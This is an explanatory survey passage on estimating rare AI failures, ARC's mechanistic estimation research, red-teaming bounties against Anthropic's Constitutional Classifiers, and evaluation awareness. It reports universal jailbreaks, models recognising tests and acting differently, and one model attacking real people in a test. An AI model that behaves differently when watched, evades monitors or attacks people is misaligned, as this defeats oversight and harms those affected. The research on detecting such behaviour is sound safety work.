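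An incomplete list of features can still be useful, because one good discovery can be enough even when much of the model remains unexplained. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so understanding a model's parts is not always the best way to monitor it.

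Some researchers still argue for understanding models completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes developing much better measures of how well people understand a network, then steadily improving results on those measures, partly by training models with few connections between their parts. According to the essay, Anthropic's circuit-tracing method gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. The essay's milestone is a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, a 2018 model with about 117 million parameters. Success would show that a working language model can be described completely, although the largest open-weight models now have trillions of parameters.

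## Estimating rare failures from the weights

A proof has to allow for every error it can't rule out. Someone who only wants a good estimate can assume that most errors cancel, as they usually do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit behind the backdoor game described earlier, is trying to develop estimates of this kind for how often a model fails, without anyone having to find a failure.

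Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan that ARC hopes to follow:

1. Monitor a model's training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Turn this structure into advice for a program that estimates the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Give the program a description of the inputs, and have it estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

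### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the basic task low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D over inputs and a rule C that returns 1 for the outputs of interest, the task is to estimate:

> Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D

Clopper–Pearson intervals bound the same kind of quantity with a stated confidence. Estimating from the weights gives a single number, which may be too high or too low, but it can be used for much rarer events. By the rule of three, even a billion harmless samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

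Rare failures matter because a model may process far more inputs in use than in training, and the inputs may change. A model might also behave well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input it could receive after release.

Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model would rate a particular token as the most likely to come next. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens drawn independently, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to get fairly accurate probabilities to compare with the estimates. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5,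 and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

One approach was importance sampling, which samples inputs from a different distribution q that makes the target more common, then corrects for the change. Each input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its original probability and q(x) is its probability under q. Suppose a model produces the target only after two particular tokens, which appear once in 100 million inputs. If q makes them appear once in ten, about a tenth of the samples produce the target and each counts as 10^−7. The average over all samples is therefore about 10^−8, the true probability. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find a suitable q, and one of their two versions adapts the GCG attack.

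The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the target's probability without finding an input that produces it. The better of its two versions records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every a with every b, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

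Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The recombination method came second, and a simpler extrapolation barely beat guessing the same probability for every target. But importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the target, so it is a form of red-teaming. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2^−256. They remain interested in extrapolation because it could work when such inputs can't be found.

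### How to score an estimate

The ranking of the methods depends on how much each kind of error costs. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is:

> p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, but a developer with a real model wouldn't know any of these probabilities.

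*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the penalty with one that stays finite at zero and can be adjusted to favor high or low estimates. The new penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator can't improve its expected score by reporting anything but its best estimate.

They also introduce a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with points that resemble the model's final activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the most probable. It discards those below a threshold, copies the rest, moves the copies at random, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the points pass each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a million.

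On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, recombination did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that kind of error, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

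The new method's main weakness is that it draws its points from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and the fit can be wrong in the tails, where the rare events are. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to this problem, especially for inputs made of random hexadecimal characters.

Both papers study outputs of a single token, which a developer could block. Harmful answers usually take many tokens. Wu and Hilton point out that C could be more complicated, such as another language model that classifies whether a piece of code contains bugs, but they didn't test this.

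### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since concentrated on mechanistic estimates, which it deduces from a model's weights instead of generalising from examples. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, sampling would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would record those 100 results but keep its previous estimate for all other inputs, unless it found something in the network that explained the pattern.

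Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate how often it fails. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a model that fails only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of failure is 10^−18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the failure itself would take about 10^18.

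However, the estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If some overlooked mechanism made all three occur together, the true probability would be 10^−6, a trillion times higher. A sound upper bound is never lower than the true probability.

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) states it as the claim that any computation that starts from a random input has a mechanistic estimator for its average output that performs at least as well as random sampling. For a trained network, the estimator may need advice about the network's structure. To prevent the advice from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to handle a range of questions about the network.

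In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition that choosing carefully what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They admit that the conjecture is bold, since it implies that someone could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

The principle is hard to prove or refute because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Hilton and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem with a stronger conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling. One way to measure this is to add up an estimator's squared errors for larger and larger samples. With N random samples, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, so the total grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. Under the conjecture, a mechanistic estimator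 could always keep the total finite.

In work published on 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up information. The researchers verified it with the proof checker Lean. Extending the counterexample to ordinary computation may require a further assumption. The matching sampling principle remains open, and Hilton and colleagues regard the counterexample as only a small setback for their wider programme. But it removes a promising way to turn the principle into a precise goal that AI systems could work on.

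### How cumulant propagation works

The best evidence for the principle so far concerns multilayer perceptrons with random weights. The task is to estimate a given network's average output when its inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Sampling does this by running the network on many inputs. Wu and colleagues instead use cumulant propagation, which never runs the network on an input.

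Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the variables. The second-order ones are their variances and covariances, which measure how much the variables spread out and vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution differs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method works through the network one layer at a time:

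1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has average 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. The cumulants of the resulting sums follow exactly from those of the inputs.
3. Apply the ReLU function. The method approximates its effect with a series of polynomials, calculates new cumulants, and keeps only those up to a chosen order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer. After the final set of weights, return the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

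The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls methods like this deduction–projection estimators. They alternate between calculating one step exactly and simplifying the result to keep the description from growing exponentially.

A tiny network shows both the method and its main source of error. It has two random inputs, x1 and x2, and computes:

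> h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = ReLU(h1 − h2)

The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both have average 0 and variance 2, and they are uncorrelated. A standard formula then gives h1 and h2 each an average of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. Their difference has average 0 and variance 1.36. If the difference were Gaussian, the average of y would be 0.47.

The true average is 0.40. The difference is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both ReLUs return 0, which a Gaussian can't represent. Including the fourth-order cumulant improves the estimate to 0.44. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of numbers instead of two, so the sums are much closer to Gaussian and the estimates are more accurate.

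Bound propagation and cumulant propagation both move a description of many inputs through a network. Bound propagation tracks the worst case, while cumulant propagation tracks variances and so accounts for small errors that cancel. Cumulant propagation is therefore more useful than interval bounds for estimating averages, but it gives no guarantee for any single input.

### Faster than sampling, but only for random networks

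In theory, cumulant propagation is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the network's width. Sampling needs computation proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while the best version of cumulant propagation needs n/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of ReLUs, and an error target that shrinks as the network gets wider. It also describes the average over random networks, so the method may do worse on individual networks.

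In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithms matched the accuracy of sampling with about 1,000 times less computation for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight layers, they began to perform worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

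Accuracy also depends on details of the algorithm. When Wu and colleagues removed two refinements, one of which handles cumulants that involve the same unit more than once, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input was greater than 3, and estimated how often the input passed in networks with three ReLU layers before the test. Their method, cumulant propagation, used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling on that scale is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million. It still beat the other methods tested at probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

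These estimates change smoothly with the weights, so developers could in principle train a model to reduce them. A dangerous event that happens once in a trillion inputs may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the model can't learn to avoid it. Training on a mechanistic estimate could reduce the event's probability without producing an example. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a slightly larger random one using only such estimates. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In a larger model, training might lower the estimate without changing the real probability, unless the estimator remained accurate throughout.

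The method works well only for networks with random weights, and training makes weights far from random. Suppose training produced a unit that fires only when ten particular units in the previous layer are active together. Low-order cumulants could miss this pattern. Tracking every group of ten among 256 units would mean calculating about 3 × 10^17 numbers, so the estimator would need information about which groups matter.

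The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network has random weights before training. The inductive step would be a method for updating the advice after each small change to the weights. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC doesn't think this works as first stated. For example, it could fail if a model began by applying a one-way function to its own weights.

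Cumulant propagation is also hard to apply to language models because it starts from a formula for the input distribution, and researchers know the distribution of text only from examples. Wu and colleagues list such distributions as a key challenge, along with trained networks and very deep random networks. They also didn't study attention.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026). Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average output. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, limits the number of arithmetic operations each program can use and scores it on its squared error, with a bonus for using fewer operations than allowed.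 The final ranking uses new networks, so a program can't win by memorising the public ones.

The first competitive phase used networks with a width of 256 and 32 layers, four times as deep as those in the original announcement. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one entry that ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs. It scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling on the public networks. Since the inputs were the same for every network, this improvement didn't come from understanding the weights.

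This is evidence that current mechanistic methods struggle with depth, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough mechanistic method exists. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. They also banned any computation that their operation counter couldn't measure. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. If sampling wins again, that would suggest that even 16 layers are too many for the methods people can now devise. If cumulant propagation wins, that would show progress on random networks but not on trained ones.

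### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

ARC has also studied trained networks small enough to examine by hand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family reads a sequence of numbers and reports the position of the second largest. ARC's results for three of these models show how quickly the difficulty grows:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | How far ARC got |
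|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | A full explanation, and an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less a full explanation, and an estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | A partial explanation, and no estimate that matched sampling |

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter model compares them by computing a score, a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive and depend on which of six regions contains the pair (x0, x1). The sign of the score determines the answer. The weights guarantee the right sign in four of the regions. In the other two, a0 and a1 differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the answer is right except when the numbers are nearly equal. The model errs on a thin wedge of inputs that makes up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the total, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate measured by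 running the model.

ARC's strict test of whether such an explanation is complete adds up how surprising each fact about the model is, in bits. One bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss. For this model, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in the four safe regions for 4, and the near-equality of a0 and a1 in the other two for 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training had to put into the model, so little remains unexplained.

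Checking regions one by one would not work for larger models, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter model, researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In the 432-parameter model, they found units that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one position is left out. These ideas were enough to design a 99 per cent accurate network by hand. But the ideas explained only 5 of the trained model's 16 hidden units, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to interpret.

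When ARC published the collection, it challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and said that success on most of the larger models would be a major breakthrough. A frontier language model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times the size of the 432-parameter model.

Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for the Max-of-K models, which are larger, but ARC's standard is to match the accuracy of sampling. The cubic proof's bound was nearly 5 percentage points below the true accuracy, so as an estimate it has a larger mean squared error than testing the model on a single random input. The bound is guaranteed, however, which an estimate that only matched the accuracy of sampling would not be.

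### Christiano's case for the programme

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes its work as a backup in case other safety methods fail. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Researchers might then have only months or years to find an alternative, so he wants to develop one in advance.

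Christiano's argument depends on two claims. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists usually assume about the patterns they study. He thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives this less than even odds.

Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and using those explanations to answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't settle. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

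These odds could justify the research, but a company can't rely on its results yet. Even if the research fully succeeded, it would estimate how likely failures are, not show that none exist.

### The gap between rare and absent

Suppose a model uses greedy decoding, and a perfectly accurate estimator finds that it fails on a random 100-token prompt with probability 10^−9. If all 10^500 prompts are equally likely, the number that fail is:

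> 10^−9 × 10^500 = 10^491

With this distribution, the true probability is either 0 or at least 10^−500, because even one failing prompt contributes that much. A proven upper bound below 10^−500 would therefore certify that no harmful input exists. The bound must be proven because one overlooked correlation could make an estimate of 10^−600 wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Estimates are more useful for ordinary changes in how people use a model. Let D be the distribution used for the estimate and D′ the distribution after release. If no input becomes more than k times likelier, the probability of failure can't rise by more than a factor of k:

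> If D′(x) ≤ k·D(x) for every x, then Pr[failure under D′] ≤ k·Pr[failure under D]

This holds because the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of the failing inputs, and each can grow by at most a factor of k. If the original probability is 10^−9 and no input becomes more than 1,000 times more likely, the new probability is at most 10^−6. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would go from about one expected failure a day to at most 1,000.

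An attacker changes the distribution much more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, fixing just two tokens and choosing the rest at random makes each matching prompt 10^10 times likelier:

| Who chooses the prompts | Largest increase for any prompt | Upper limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The original random process | None | 10^−9 |
| Users whose habits have changed | 1,000 times | 10^−6 |
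| An attacker who fixes two tokens | 10^10 times | No useful limit |
| An attacker who chooses all 100 tokens | 10^500 times | No useful limit |

In the last two rows, the formula gives a number greater than 1, so the estimate no longer rules anything out. The attacker still has to find a failing prompt. If one prompt in a billion fails, random guessing would take about a billion attempts on average, but attacks such as GCG use the model's gradients to search much more efficiently.

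Developers can partly address this by including known attacks in D. If 1 per cent of the prompts come from a particular attack program, that program's success rate can be at most 100 times the overall probability of failure. If the overall probability is 10^−9, the program's success rate is at most 10^−7 per prompt. This limit would not apply to a new attack that often produces prompts the program rarely or never produces.

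## What thousands of hours of red-teaming can show

Red-teaming means searching for harmful inputs, by hand or with automated attacks. Finding one disproves the claim that none exist, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. A failed search can still be informative if the searchers were skilled, persistent and motivated. The best-documented searches of this kind targeted Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

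### The 2025 bug bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two filters, both fine-tuned language models. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. Another model used this list to write training examples for the filters.

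The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need detailed and reliable help with nearly all of them.

Anthropic ran the test as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions, a description of how the system worked, and an offer of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer passed if an automated grader scored it at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could submit a second attempt after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720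 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

Participants sent in 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none contained answers to all ten. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report contained more than five, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

These results depend on the questions and the grading. Only four reports got an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got an answer to the easiest, so ten different questions might have led to a different verdict. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grader instead of getting past the filters. One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't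 count this as a failure of the filters, and a proof about the model's weights would have missed the error.

The system was also impractical, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. An improved version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without filters. It blocked 95 per cent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone.

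In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels of questions. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, announced that users had broken it after five days, more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

### Later versions

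*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the system with similar bounties, each with eight questions. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
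|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1, after 100 hours | 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None | 28 |
| A probe, then a filter for suspicious exchanges | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None | 3.5 |

The probe in the last version calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to the second filter, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version, and the only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours.

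The "none" in the third row applies only to the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so whether a system passes can depend on who attacks it.

The gain in security suggested by the fall in vulnerabilities is also much less certain than the savings in compute. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Even with no real improvement, there would be a 12 per cent probability of seeing one or none if the number varied purely by chance. The guarded models also differed, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions along the way.

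### Every system has fallen so far

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

The expert time needed to jailbreak some models has risen. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, puts the figures at 10 minutes and, six months later, 7 hours.

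Safeguards protect against some harms better than others. Davies reports that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Better safeguards therefore seem to come from companies' work on them, and a more capable model won't necessarily be harder to break.

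### What a failed search proves

Strictly speaking, a failed search covers only the prompts that someone tried, and even some of those might get a harmful answer on another try, because models sample their answers.

More general conclusions need assumptions about how the participants compare with other attackers. Suppose the 183 active participants in the first bounty were a random sample of all would-be attackers. None succeeded, so the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 1.6 per cent of such attackers would succeed with similar effort. That still allows 160 successes among 10,000 attackers. Real attackers may also have more time or skill than the participants, or a stronger motive than $15,000.

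A different calculation estimates how much a search has missed. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds of thing that a random sample has not yet turned up. Their estimate of it is:

> missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (size of the sample)

For example, a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection of attacks. Of these, 940 fail, 56 succeed by one of three methods that each appear several times, and four succeed by different methods that each appear once. The estimated missing mass is 4/1,000, so about four of the next 1,000 prompts should succeed by a method the tester has never seen.

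This works because comparing a new random prompt with the 1,000 is almost the same as picking one of the 1,000 at random and comparing it with the other 999. No other prompt shares its method if it is one of the four that used a unique method, which has a probability of exactly 4/1,000. A new prompt therefore has about the same chance of using an unseen method.

If all 1,000 prompts fail, the estimated success rate is zero, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent.

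Like other averages over random prompts, the estimate is unreliable against attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. Even if the unseen methods make up only 0.001 per cent of the collection, an attacker who finds one can use it in every prompt.

Counts from a bounty can also mislead because participants reuse whatever worked before. The same few methods appear repeatedly and fewer appear only once, so the estimate falls even if just as many methods remain undiscovered. Once the developer fixes the known flaws, attackers change their approach, and the old sample no longer represents what they will try.

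### Forecasting from a small sample

Testers also learn more if they record how close each prompt came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability p, the probability that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour. Many prompts that seem to fail have a small but positive p. The aim is to predict the highest p among many thousands of prompts from the values for a few hundred.

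Let p(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. The highest p among n random prompts will usually be somewhere near p(n). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel form, for the score ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score of the one-in-n prompt, ψ(n), then lies on a straight line when n is large:

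> ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In terms of the probability itself, the forecast is:

> −ln p(n) = C·n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a p above 10^−4. As n grows from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts the same proportional drop with each further tenfold increase in n, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then cause harm about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about once in 10,000 tries for the worst of the 1,000 test prompts.

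Many small probabilities can also add up. If users send n prompts and the model answers each once, the probability of at least one harmful answer is:

> 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

With 500,000 prompts and a p of 10^−5 for each, this comes to more than 99 per cent.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their versions from before safety training, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, the behaviour was producing a specific harmful sentence, because a single forward pass gives the sentence's exact probability.

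The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 later ones, this rose to 86 per cent. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

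Real harmful answers can take many forms, so a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and checked them for a keyword that indicated harm. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the highest probability of such an answer would exceed one half. In another experiment, the prompts set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant for some business or profession, and the forecasts were of how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or similar option in a multiple-choice question. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 where a developer most needs a forecast, on questions for which no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely choice.

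All of this assumes that the test and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues study attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies, and acknowledge that real attackers may. Their later samples were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a popular service may receive billions of prompts. The line depends on only ten prompts, and a small test may not reach far enough into the tail for the Gumbel form to hold.

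The method also can't show that no harmful input exists. As n grows, C·n^(−k) shrinks towards zero and p(n) approaches 1, so the formula always predicts that a large enough sample will contain a prompt that nearly always works. In the example above, the forecast passes 50 per cent at about 2.4 billion prompts.

### When a model recognises a test

Predicting a model's behaviour from tests also requires that it behave the same way when nobody is testing it. The title of O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* refers to a model's ability to detect a test. A model that can do this might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or appear safer than it is.

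Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 per cent of prompts in ordinary use but never when a prompt looks like a test. Testers who try a million prompts, all recognisable as tests, see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. The true rate is more than 3,000 times higher, and another billion tests of the same kind would only move the bound further from it. The earlier rule for changes in how people use a model doesn't help, because it requires a limit k on how much likelier any prompt becomes, and no such limit exists when the prompts that cause failures had no chance of appearing in the test.

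This problem is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says the institute's tests of unreleased models show that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

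A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped its behaviour, and found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

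Testers often learn that a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. AISI measured how difficult a maths problem could be before models needed to write down steps to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. A model that can do this could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

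Bad behaviour remains good evidence even when a model recognises a test, so recognition weakens a pass much more than a fail. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model suspects a simulation.

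Whether a model suspects a test also matters less for some safeguards than for others. Constitutional Classifiers score text, and they provided most of the protection in the first bounty. On a sample of participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14 per cent of the time against the model alone and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers. Any suspicion by the guarded model that it was being tested could have made only a small difference to that gap.

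### Searching with white-box tools

Access to a model's internals can make a search more productive, as it did for the GCG attack and for Shone and Dunlap's audit of fine-tuned models. Jones and colleagues used exact token probabilities to rank prompts that had all seemed to fail.

White-box tools can also detect what doesn't appear in a model's text. Anthropic's 43 per cent figure came from an investigator who used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states, so it could include awareness that the model never expressed in writing.

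The most encouraging evidence comes from models in which researchers have planted a hidden goal. Jordan Taylor, who works at AISI, wrote in May 2026 that auditors can usually find such goals, for example with white-box techniques, if the model is aware of them. Researchers can use planted goals to measure how often a search succeeds when there is something to find. If auditors find 90 per cent of planted goals, and they thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a new model had a hidden goal, a search that finds nothing should lower that chance to about 0.5 per cent. But this holds only if a goal that arose by accident in training would be as easy to find as a planted one. Taylor warns that today's conditions may be unusually easy, and that models will get better at subverting oversight.

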